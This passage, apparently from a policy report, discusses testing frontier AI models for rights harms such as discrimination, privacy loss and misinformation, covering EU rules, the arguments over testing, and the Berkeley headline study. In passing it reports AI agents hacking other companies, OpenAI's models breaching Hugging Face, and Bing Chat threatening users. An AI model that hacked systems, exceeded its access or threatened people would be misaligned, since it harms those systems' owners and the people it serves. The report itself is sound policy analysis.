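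How many rights risks qualify depends on the meaning of "specific". If it means that only frontier models can cause the harm, few will qualify. Manipulation might not qualify either, since weaker models can also write propaganda, but the code exempts it from the test. If "specific" means that advanced capabilities make the harm considerably worse, many more rights risks could qualify. The appendix suggests the stricter meaning, because a risk that merely increases with capabilities has only a "contributing" characteristic.

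This weakens one of CDT's replies. CDT cites research in which larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of African-American English as proof that rights risks emerge from high-impact capabilities. Under the final text, such an increase would not be enough by itself. Other evidence points the opposite way. In Gao and colleagues' hiring tests, only a 2023 model significantly favoured White names. Discrimination may grow with capability in one task and shrink in another, so a developer that decides the matter without testing is partly guessing.

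The EU's rules also treat reach inconsistently. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 rivalled leading models even though, judging by DeepSeek's statements, its training stayed below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as one with systemic risk, partly because of how many people and businesses use it. But once the model is designated, its reach alone cannot make discrimination a systemic risk under the code.

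The drafters also had workable measures against bias to draw on. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields that included discrimination and bias, who judged many of the 27 proposed measures effective and technically feasible. The survey collected opinions and did not test the measures, but it appeared only months before the third draft.

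### The argument from other laws

The drafters named four laws that could deal with the risks they had moved: the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They could also point to Article 1 of the AI Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, which aims to protect fundamental rights against "the harmful effects of AI systems". CDT responded to the drafters' argument about each law in turn.

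Lending is one of the drafters' best examples of how the AI Act's rules for systems protect fundamental rights. The Act classes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, and a bank that uses it must assess the effects on those rights. CDT objects that most private companies have no such duty, and that a powerful model can be part of a product that is not high-risk. For example, these rules might not cover a chatbot that advised women to ask for lower salaries than men.

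CDT also argues that the makers of high-risk systems need only manage risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which would leave out bias that comes from the model. This overstates the gap, because the maker can choose another model, remove details from the application or check the results, and Roy and colleagues showed how much a clearer prompt can change a model's behaviour. But such measures are unreliable, and in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests an instruction not to discriminate stopped working once the prompts became realistic. The maker also rarely sees the training data, and CDT notes that the third draft did not oblige developers to tell their customers what they had done to detect bias.

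The timing of the rules for high-risk systems further weakens the drafters' case. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now calls this the "original" date, which suggests that they have been postponed. If so, part of the protection that the drafters relied on would be missing until the rules apply.

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, can bind a model's developer directly, whatever products others build, so it answers the privacy concern better than the other three laws do. CDT objects that its application to models is unsettled, because data protection authorities decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous and therefore outside the law. CDT wanted the code to set common expectations for developers. The GDPR also offers little help to someone whose lawful question a model refuses to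 answer.

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to fundamental rights. An AI developer has this duty only if it also runs such a service. xAI belongs to a company that has one, the social network X, where xAI's Grok model answers questions, but Anthropic has none. CDT adds that in the first round of risk reports, platforms concentrated on what their users post and neglected the design of their own services, including their algorithms.

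The Digital Markets Act keeps markets open by regulating "gatekeepers", the companies that control major platforms. CDT points out that it covers only some model developers and does not require anyone to assess risks to fundamental rights. The drafters' reason for including it is unclear.

Together these laws give real protection to loan applicants and some protection to anyone whose personal data is in a model. They apply mostly to finished products or to particular kinds of company. None expressly requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for discrimination before release, when the developer could still change the training.

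### Company frameworks and the Commission's first inquiries

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to ALLAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Each signatory to that chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Companies started from frameworks that contained little about rights. In March 2025, the civil society groups that signed CDT's joint letter examined the frameworks the drafters had cited, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They found that only one, which they did not name, tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. All of these frameworks predate the final code, so they may not reflect what signatories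 do now.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework based on the third draft of the code. The template's section on known unacceptable risks covers only the four compulsory ones, and a separate part deals with discovering others. A company can test for bias without mentioning it in a framework, as Anthropic's system cards show. Leaving bias out still matters, because companies use the framework to commit to holding back a model if its test results are too bad.

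The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

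The first enforcement test, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October, concerns security and came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. These inquiries are unlikely to settle when discrimination or privacy loss counts as a systemic risk, so for now each developer decides for itself.

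## Arguments for and against testing models for rights harms

Most people who have argued about whether developers should have to address discrimination or privacy loss were thinking of laws. Some of their arguments are weaker, and others stronger, when applied to voluntary testing.

### Scarce testers and the worst dangers

The British government defended dropping bias from its AI Security Institute's work as a matter of priorities. "The first job of any government is keeping its citizens safe," a spokesperson said in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*. The spokesperson said the institute would deal with the most serious risks, while the government would support regulators and "market innovation" in tackling bias.

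There is a good argument for this. Testing teams are small and have little time with a model before its release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the American team "tiny" and adds that it has no permanent leader. A model that helped someone make a pathogen could contribute to a very large number of deaths, which nobody could undo, whereas a developer can often correct a biased model in the next version. A pandemic therefore ranks above bias on the United Nations' measures of severity.

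The usual reply is that rights harms are already happening. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes evidence of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that affects ethnic minorities most, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face recognition in public places without consent. The committee warned that the scale and speed of AI use can quickly make such harms huge. These examples show that AI already harms people's rights, but they are weaker evidence for testing frontier models, because face recognition and prisoner profiling usually run on specialised software that chatbot tests would not cover.

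Many of the tests are also cheap. Gao and colleagues' hiring test took about 48,000 short questions per model. If each question ran to 1,500 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) and a million tokens cost a dollar, the test would cost about $72. Running it seven times to allow for noise would cost roughly $500, or $5,000 on a model ten times as expensive. These prices are illustrative and leave out the researchers' time, but once someone has built such a test, running it on another model costs little.

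The two kinds of work also draw on somewhat different people. A microbiologist who stops testing for weapons risks does not become an expert on employment discrimination, or vice versa. Limited resources matter more for a small government institute, which has one budget and a few weeks of access, than for a developer with thousands of employees.

The priority argument therefore supports testing for catastrophes first and spending more on those tests. It gives little reason to skip cheap tests for other harms, and it can delay work on present harms indefinitely. In October 2025 a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had described its planned AI bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

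### The model or the product

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), thinks governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. One argument for this, made in a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, is that uncertainty about regulation discourages open-source releases and favours large companies over start-ups. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness defending the British government's approach said that equality, data protection and human rights law already apply, and that liability is the same whether a decision comes from AI or from an older statistical method. On this view, if a bank turns down borrowers because of their ethnicity, the bank's lending system is what should be tested.

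Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments give this argument technical support, since a test of the model alone would have missed the gaps that appeared with realistic prompts.

Data & Society, an American research institute, also objects to concentrating on the model, though it wants much more regulation than Casado does. *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, from May 2026, responded to the administration's plan to test frontier models before release. The institute called government oversight long overdue but rejected "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment". It wanted oversight throughout development and use, and pointed to audits, assessments of deployed systems' wider effects, and basic privacy protections. It also cited a report in which CAISI itself had called monitoring after release crucial. The institute objected to the government relying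 on model testing alone, not to the testing itself.

The argument for testing the model itself is that product makers can inspect or change little of it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large developers are too free to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are "not in the best position to identify risks". Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations would give developers due diligence duties too.

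Derek Mobley's experience shows how a shared supplier can affect many of one person's job applications. Mobley, who is suing Workday, applied for many jobs through its systems. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* reports that rejections often came within hours, and that he suspects the algorithms of discriminating by age, race and mental health. He has not proved this. Workday sells a finished product, so the case is not directly about a general-purpose model, but such a model can underlie several competing products at once.

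Suppose a thousand employers build hiring tools on the same model. If the developer tests the model with realistic prompts and finds a gap between groups, it can retrain the model or warn all thousand employers. If it finds no gap, each employer still has to test its own tool, because the tool's instructions to the model may bring out a gap that the developer's test didn't.

### Who decides what counts as bias

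Peter Kyle's remark that the British institute's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias touched on a worry about government power as well as priorities. Officials who control early access, export licences and government contracts have considerable influence over a developer. If those officials also score its models for fairness, the developer has a reason to train the models to suit whoever is in office.

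Recent events in the United States make this argument a practical concern. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have been reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports fears that the secrecy around federal testing could hide corruption and manipulation of AI. No court has upheld this allegation. The administration also has an order on ideological bias in models. Readers who trust the present officials can test the argument by imagining those officials' opponents in the same posts.

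Supporters of rights testing argue that officials don't need to invent a standard, because human rights law already provides one. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI's effects on human rights. Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution includes non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among the rights at risk, and calls for assessments to help states and businesses find and deal with harm.

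This agreement is very general. States can pass a resolution without a vote and still disagree about what non-discrimination requires of a hiring tool, and under this one, governments should take account of different national contexts. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

Even the legal meaning of discrimination is disputed in the United States. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, while disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. The Trump administration is trying to end liability for disparate impact. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, argues in *When Machines Discriminate* that the attempt rests on legal errors and that the doctrine is still law.

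This dispute affects some tests much more than others. A paired test changes only one trait, so different answers are evidence of disparate treatment, which both sides accept as discrimination. A test that compares how many real applicants a system accepts from each group comes closer to measuring disparate impact, so the two sides will disagree about whether the same results show discrimination.

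A testing body can also measure a gap in how a model treats different groups and leave courts, customers and legislators to decide whether it is too large. For example, it could report that a model favours one group by three percentage points. Someone would still have to choose the groups and the questions. This approach works less well for freedom of expression, because the score itself often depends on judging whether an answer was balanced.

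Leaving rights harms out of a testing programme does not make it neutral. Domino and Weedon, writing in September 2026, argue that the risks companies and governments present as objective result from human choices about what to name and measure. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) uses the example of a set of proposals for Congress that the White House published in March. The proposals have seven priorities, including free speech and child protection, but omit algorithmic bias and most of data privacy. Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN that if the government moves away from questions about training data, it risks leaving those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

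The danger of political control is a strong reason to keep the tests away from a ministry and to publish the methods, but it is not a good reason to not test at all.

### Whether the evidence is too thin

Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" when speaking about the Trump administration's priorities. He said "there really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". He later joined the White House as an adviser (Axios, *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers*, 2025).

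Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, makes a more careful but general argument that does not discuss discrimination. He thinks lawmakers should add new rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning the new kind of danger it brings compared with existing computer systems. He cites two warnings he considers false alarms, that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election. Casado invests in technology companies and has acknowledged the conflict of interest, telling an audience, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation" (Fortune, 2024).

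*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both men and gives the fullest answer. The paper says evidence is valuable, but argues that the existing evidence covers some harms better than others for reasons unrelated to how serious each harm is.

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
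- Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may go on associating different groups with different qualities, which is much harder to detect.
- Researchers tend to look for the harms they know. Work on fairness in the West concentrates on race and gender, and can miss discrimination by caste in India.
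- Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from people with ties to them.

They then divide regulation into two types. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to assess risks, let outsiders assess them or report incidents. A shortage of evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but it doesn't justify delaying process rules in the same way, because these would produce the missing evidence.

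Parts of their case are less convincing. They compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, but people with bad motives can make a sound argument, and sometimes the evidence is thin. They also assume that process rules cost little compared with substantive ones, without giving figures. Their central distinction between the two kinds of rules holds despite both objections, and it applies even more clearly to voluntary tests. A voluntary test prohibits nothing, so requiring proof of harm before anyone runs it would be circular.

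Recent evidence gives some support to Helberg's factual claim. Several hiring studies found little or no bias based on applicants' names, though Bone and colleagues found a bias against older applicants. This evidence is not "massive", but it is enough to show that whether a model is biased depends on the trait, the task and the prompt, which researchers learned by testing.

Casado's idea of marginal risk is useful even to people who reject his conclusion. A model with a two-point gap may reduce discrimination if it replaces recruiters whose own gap was five points. It may also increase discrimination if hundreds of employers whose prejudices used to differ all use one model with the same bias. A test needs to compare the model's gap with the recruiters' gap, and the effect of one shared bias with the effect of many different ones. Advocates of testing should also say which results would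 persuade them to drop a test, since an evidence-based approach requires that too.

### Whether voluntary tests help or hinder the law

Many civil rights groups want something that no developer can decline. On 16 July 2026 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wrote with allied groups to a commission on AI set up by Democrats in the House of Representatives. It asked for:

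- mandatory bias testing, with independent audits to detect disparate impact in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits
- liability for disparate impact, for developers as well as the businesses that use their systems
- a right for people who suffer harm to sue, alongside enforcement by federal and state authorities
- no federal law that overrides protections in the states.

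The letter does not mention voluntary testing of models, but the coalition reports a poll, run by its own research centre with a consultancy, in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

Voluntary tests could make such a law less likely. A legislator who hears that developers already test for bias may see less need to require it, even if the developers chose the tests and published only the flattering results. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary transparency can mislead in this way. Data & Society raised a related concern about a proposed White House working group that, according to early reports, would include only officials and companies. It feared that the group would formalise collaboration with the companies under evaluation and exclude independent researchers, workers and communities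 affected by AI.

Britain has had voluntary testing since 2023 and still has no law on frontier AI safety. This is consistent with the theory that voluntary testing takes the place of legislation but doesn't prove it, because governments have other reasons to avoid regulating a growing industry. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a regulator, the government made no commitments by the deadline for its answer, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. By then the British institute had not worked on bias for more than a year and a half, so its tests probably didn't reassure ministers about discrimination.

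Voluntary testing can also help prepare for legislation, since a legislature cannot sensibly require an audit that nobody knows how to do. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about auditing and its pitfalls. Tests that developers and researchers have already tried would show lawmakers which measures are reliable.

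The law affects whether developers test voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later show the documents to a jury. A developer that runs a bias test creates this kind of document. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights adds that if victims had to prove intentional discrimination, companies would have "a perverse incentive" to remain ignorant of what their systems do. Liability for disparate impact removes some of the advantage of ignorance, and a legal duty to test would mean developers could not choose to remain ignorant. Without either, a conscientious developer that tests its models takes on a legal risk that competitors avoid by not testing.

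The opposite fear is that adding rights to a safety programme would turn it into a box-ticking exercise. A team with twenty categories to cover and a release date to meet might run one standard questionnaire for each and investigate none of them properly. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns more broadly that AI risk management is heading towards technocratic practices that suit the companies building models but do too little to reduce harm. It proposes involving more kinds of expertise and looking beyond the model to organisations and professional training, which cutting the list of harms would not achieve.

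Domino and Weedon argue that when people treat risk as something inside a model, managing it becomes a job for the developer's technical staff, and accountability and remedy get less attention. Their example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Coverage focused on a "rogue" agent, and the independent investigation excluded governance from its scope even though it described several human decisions that had contributed to the breach. A discrimination score could have the same effect. A developer might lower the score and consider the problem solved, while someone the model had wrongly rejected still had nobody to complain to.

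### Three decisions that people run together

The easiest of these questions is whether anyone should test for rights harms. The arguments about scarce staff, political control and products concern who should test and how much weight to give the results. Only the objection that the evidence is thin bears on whether to test at all, and testing is the way to resolve it.

Whether the same body should test for both weapons risks and discrimination is a harder question. A security institute has early access to models, and its staff know how to run large evaluations. But it may also have secrecy rules, close ties to ministers and no knowledge of employment law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access. The report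 lists a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies, separately from a duty on developers to prevent harm. The institute could share its access and technical help with an equality or data protection regulator, which would choose what to measure. Developers would have to agree, since they give the institute access voluntarily.

The remaining decision is whether a bad result should delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and lists the lack of any power to halt a release among the gaps in British law. Under a voluntary programme, the developer decides, and it can reasonably treat rights harms differently. If a model outputs people's medical records, the developer should hold it back, because that harm is irreversible. For a small gap in hiring recommendations,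 it might warn customers, forbid that use until it has fixed the problem, or release the model because the one already on sale is more biased and a delay would leave employers using it for longer.

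## Turning a right into a test

A right is a general statement. To turn it into a test, researchers can either ask a model questions about rights or give it a task that people use it for and check whether the results could harm anyone.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions for *UDHRBench*, covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and put them to four models. They judged that 73% of ChatGPT 5.1's answers agreed with the Declaration, against 45% of Grok 4.1's. The coverage is impressive, but some of the scoring is contestable. One question was whether the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but committed no violence. Grok and Gemini supported detention, and the researchers marked both answers as wrong because they read Article 9 as forbidding detention for what someone is expected to do. But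 Article 9 forbids "arbitrary" detention, and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. The same people wrote the questions and marked the answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason about human rights law, starting with the right to water. Leading models scored about 50 to 57%. The result is useful to a charity that wants legal help from a model, but a model could pass a test like this and still discriminate when ranking job applicants.

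### From a setting to a score

Raman and colleagues, at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a three-step procedure that begins with a use of the model.

1. Choose a setting and the tasks within it. Evaluators take a real use, such as assessing loan applicants, and trace how the model's outputs reach people and which rights they could affect. If several tasks qualify, evaluators give priority to those that are common, affect many people or affect vulnerable people, such as judging how much personal care a disabled person needs.
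2. Design the measures. Evaluators define a bad output for each task. The share of bad outputs stands for likelihood, a ranking of how bad they are stands for scale, and differences between social groups stand for scope.
3. Interpret the numbers right by right. For each right, evaluators combine the rate of bad outputs with how often people use the model for the task, and judge how serious the risk is.

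Remediability, the remaining measure of severity in the UN Guiding Principles, is considered only at the third step because it depends on who is using the model and what they can do about a mistake. Suppose a model writes a false headline. A newspaper whose editor checks every headline can fix it before publication. A website that publishes automatically cannot, and a later correction may never reach the people who saw the headline on social media. The words are the same in both cases, so no measure based on the words could distinguish them.

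### The Springfield headlines

The Berkeley researchers tried the procedure on political journalism. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The moderators corrected him on air, but the claim spread quickly. The researchers chose headline writing as the task because newsrooms already use models for it and many people read only the headline. They identified access to information and freedom of thought as the rights at risk.

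They collected 14 articles from 14 news organisations, including Fox, *The New York Times*, Russia Today, three local papers in Ohio and *The Haitian Times*. Five models then wrote headlines for every article. Because journalists word their requests differently, the researchers used 12 prompts, which combined three choices:

- whether to ask for the style of the Associated Press;
- whether to ask for a summary of the article;
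- whether to ask for a "clear, unbiased" headline, a "factual, informative" one, or neither.

For access to information, they sorted the headlines by whether each corrected the false claim explicitly, implicitly or not at all. "Trump falsely claims immigrants are eating pets" would be an explicit correction. "Trump Repeats Debunked Claims About Haitian Immigrants During Debate" counted as an implicit correction, and "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets" counted as no correction.

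Two of the researchers labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 originals by hand. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on half the headlines by chance but agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. That is strong agreement, though it shows only that they applied the labels in the same way.

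A program then labelled all the headlines by looking for keywords. It matched the human labels 78.6% of the time. By its count, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it.

### Why the models have no single ranking

Claude Sonnet 3.7 explicitly corrected the claim more often than any other model. But when it failed to correct the claim, it named the Haitians' ethnicity more often than any other model. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it to give the share of all headlines that both left the claim uncorrected and named the group.

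| Model | Explicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines that named the ethnic group | All headlines that did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

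Raman and colleagues suggest that when Claude failed, it often emphasised the group that the claim targeted. A simpler explanation is that Claude named Haitians in most of its headlines, whether or not they failed. Two of the 14 original headlines named them, and Claude's rate was 68 percentage points higher, or roughly 83% of all its headlines. On these figures, Claude named the group somewhat less often when it failed than overall. The same is true of the other four models.

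The 72.8% is also a share of a small number of failures, since Claude rarely failed. Gemini has a better percentage, but it produced more headlines that attached an uncorrected falsehood to a named group. A newspaper that most wanted to avoid such headlines would choose GPT-4o, while one that wanted falsehoods called false as often as possible would choose Claude.

Any overall score would have to weight the different failures, and the weights would be value judgements. For ethnic labels, it isn't even clear whether including or omitting them is better. The researchers point out that naming Haitians can reinforce a harmful association, but leaving them out can hide whom the claim was aimed at.

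Some of the differences are also too small to support a ranking. Each of the 14 articles supplied about 7% of a model's headlines, so replacing one could easily have reversed the one-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o in uncorrected headlines.

### How far the results can be trusted

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The study is still useful as a trial of the method.

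The keyword labels are a weak point. If they were wrong 21% of the time in both directions, a model that corrected every headline would still appear to fail on 21% of them. Claude and GPT-4o had failure rates below 21%, so the labels for correction must be more accurate than the average label or err mostly in one direction. Raman and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy figure for the correction labels.

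The categories are also a problem. One of the examples of a headline with no correction, "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", does not mention pets. The original article was about another Ohio town's efforts to welcome immigrants, so a headline writer could reasonably leave the falsehood out. A better test would have a category for headlines that don't repeat the claim, and would measure separately whether leaving it out misleads the reader.

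All the articles were in English and about one American news event. The researchers accept that their measures may not suit medicine, law or even a news story about tax policy. They consider this acceptable because a company using the procedure needs conclusions only about its own use. That reasoning is fair for a newspaper choosing a headline tool, but it works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, which would have to choose among thousands of uses and run a separate test for each one it chose.

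### From a slanted headline to freedom of thought

To study freedom of thought, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to place each model-generated headline on a scale from left-leaning to right-leaning. They compared it with the headline the news organisation had published. The models significantly strengthened the original slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. They also named Haitians far more often than the original headlines did.

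On this basis, the researchers rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high. They had rated the likelihood of harm to access to information as only medium, although 18.5% of headlines left the falsehood uncorrected. They set no threshold for turning a percentage into a rating, so another team could reverse the two ratings using the same numbers.

The legal step is also open to dispute. Raman and colleagues describe freedom of thought as the right to hold opinions without interference and place it in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But Shaheed's report as UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, *Freedom of thought* (2021), explains that the covenant protects opinion separately, in Article 19(1). The two rights are closely related, and both are absolute. According to *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human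 rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, states cannot suspend their obligations on freedom of thought even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

Because this right is absolute, the bar for what counts as interference must be high. Otherwise most newspapers would interfere with it every day. Shaheed notes that the drafters of the Universal Declaration did not treat ordinary persuasion as interference. He suggests identifying manipulation by considering whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, whether the influencer had much more power, and whether harm resulted. *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference* (2025) proposes a similar threshold that also considers how important the affected thoughts are and how often and for how long the influence occurs.

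One slanted headline would probably not meet this threshold, since readers expect headlines to have an angle. The argument would be stronger if hundreds of newsrooms used the same model for months, it pushed their coverage in one direction, and nobody told the readers. The study did not test for that, and it had no readers, so it measured changes in wording rather than in opinions. Its conclusions about access to information are better supported, because anyone can see from a headline whether it repeats a false claim without correcting it.

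### What HUDERIA covers that a model test cannot

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing whole systems. The full guidance is in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). HUDERIA uses the same measures of severity and likelihood as the Berkeley procedure, though it calls remediability "reversibility". Its four elements are an analysis of the system's context, consultation with people it may affect, an assessment of the risks, and a plan for dealing with them.

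Suppose a newspaper group wants a system that writes and publishes headlines automatically. Under HUDERIA, the group would first consider "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether its current editors would do the job better and whether it has enough staff to manage the risks. A model test cannot answer these questions, because testing assumes that someone will use the model.

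The group would also work out how many people the system could reach, including indirectly. The Berkeley study's measure of scope could not be used for this because it recorded which group a headline named, while the number of readers depends on the publisher.

Then the group would decide whether to consult the people at risk. Haitian residents of Springfield might describe consequences of a false headline that no researcher had thought to measure. HUDERIA users should also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, and whose views are missing.

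The plan for dealing with harm follows an order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them. This is clearer than the Berkeley treatment of remediability, which covers both an editor's check before publication and a correction afterwards. A publisher may be good at preventing harm through checks but bad at repairing it through corrections, or the reverse. The newspaper group would also give people a way to seek a remedy where appropriate, and repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings changed.

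HUDERIA has weaknesses of its own. It is not binding, sets no minimum standard and leaves its users to decide how to combine the measures, so two organisations could assess the same system and reach opposite conclusions. Consultation is optional, and the Council of Europe had not yet written the detailed materials for it when it published the guidance in April 2026.

There is little evidence yet of how well the method works in practice. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a trial on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. A working group used AI to draft sample answers on the tool's risk factors. The exercise raised points that earlier discussions had missed, but the group concluded that a detailed and balanced assessment would need much more work by people.

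The two methods work well together because an organisation using HUDERIA has to estimate how likely each harm is, and without test results it may have to guess. A developer could publish the error rates from a headline test, and each newspaper could combine these rates with what it knows about its readers, editors and corrections.

### How the setting changes the risks

The rest of the Berkeley procedure depends on the setting that evaluators choose first. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) gives an idea of how much this choice matters. Popken and Raman interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, journalism and education. With some exceptions, people in the Global South used models for more ambitious tasks, sometimes in place of lawyers, teachers or journalists who were in short supply. People in Europe, North America and Oceania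 tended to be more cautious.

In Singapore, a chatbot gives legal information to people in small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part. It helps people who could not afford advice, but a wrong answer could lead someone to lose a valid claim, and there may be no professional to notice the error. A lawyer who asked a model the same question could check the answer before relying on it. Even if the model's error rate were the same in both settings, the risk to access to justice would be much greater in the tribunal.

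Journalism also looks different from the Springfield case. Journalists in South Africa use models for sports reports and stories based on press releases, and in India for weather and stock market reports. Political slant is hardly an issue in a sports score. The danger is that a journalist publishes a wrong figure or forecast without checking it, and readers act on it. An evaluator who visited only these newsrooms would probably test for factual accuracy but not partisanship.

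In the United Arab Emirates, an AI tutor translates lessons between Arabic and English and turns them into audio for students with disabilities. Evaluators would need to test whether the translations are accurate and whether the audio leaves anything out. In Mexico, one teacher had students check ChatGPT's answers to mathematics and physics questions, which may strengthen their critical thinking. But some Mexican schools have only one computer. Their students may lose out because they cannot use the model at all, and testing its outputs would not reveal this.

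With fewer than three interviews per country on average, these accounts can't show how common each use is. They are more useful as a list of settings a developer might otherwise overlook. Popken and Raman also spoke to companies that develop language models, and none reported evaluating harms in many countries at once. Where companies assessed risks to human rights at all, they mostly did so when building a model into a product.

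Testing in more settings would require new materials and local knowledge for each one. For the Singapore tribunals, a developer would need realistic questions from people without legal training, the current local rules, and someone who knows those rules well enough to mark the answers. It could not do this for every country and profession, so it would have to choose. The Berkeley criteria suggest starting where many people already use the model, mistakes are serious and nobody checks the output. Developers' usage records can help show where many people use the model, but developers would need to ask people there how serious mistakes are and whether anyone checks the output.

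## Testing for privacy loss

Testing for privacy loss requires four kinds of test, which cover memorisation, signs that a particular document was in the training data, inferences about people, and disclosure by assistants with access to someone's email or files. A good result on one kind of test is only weak evidence that a model would do well on the others.

### Memorisation

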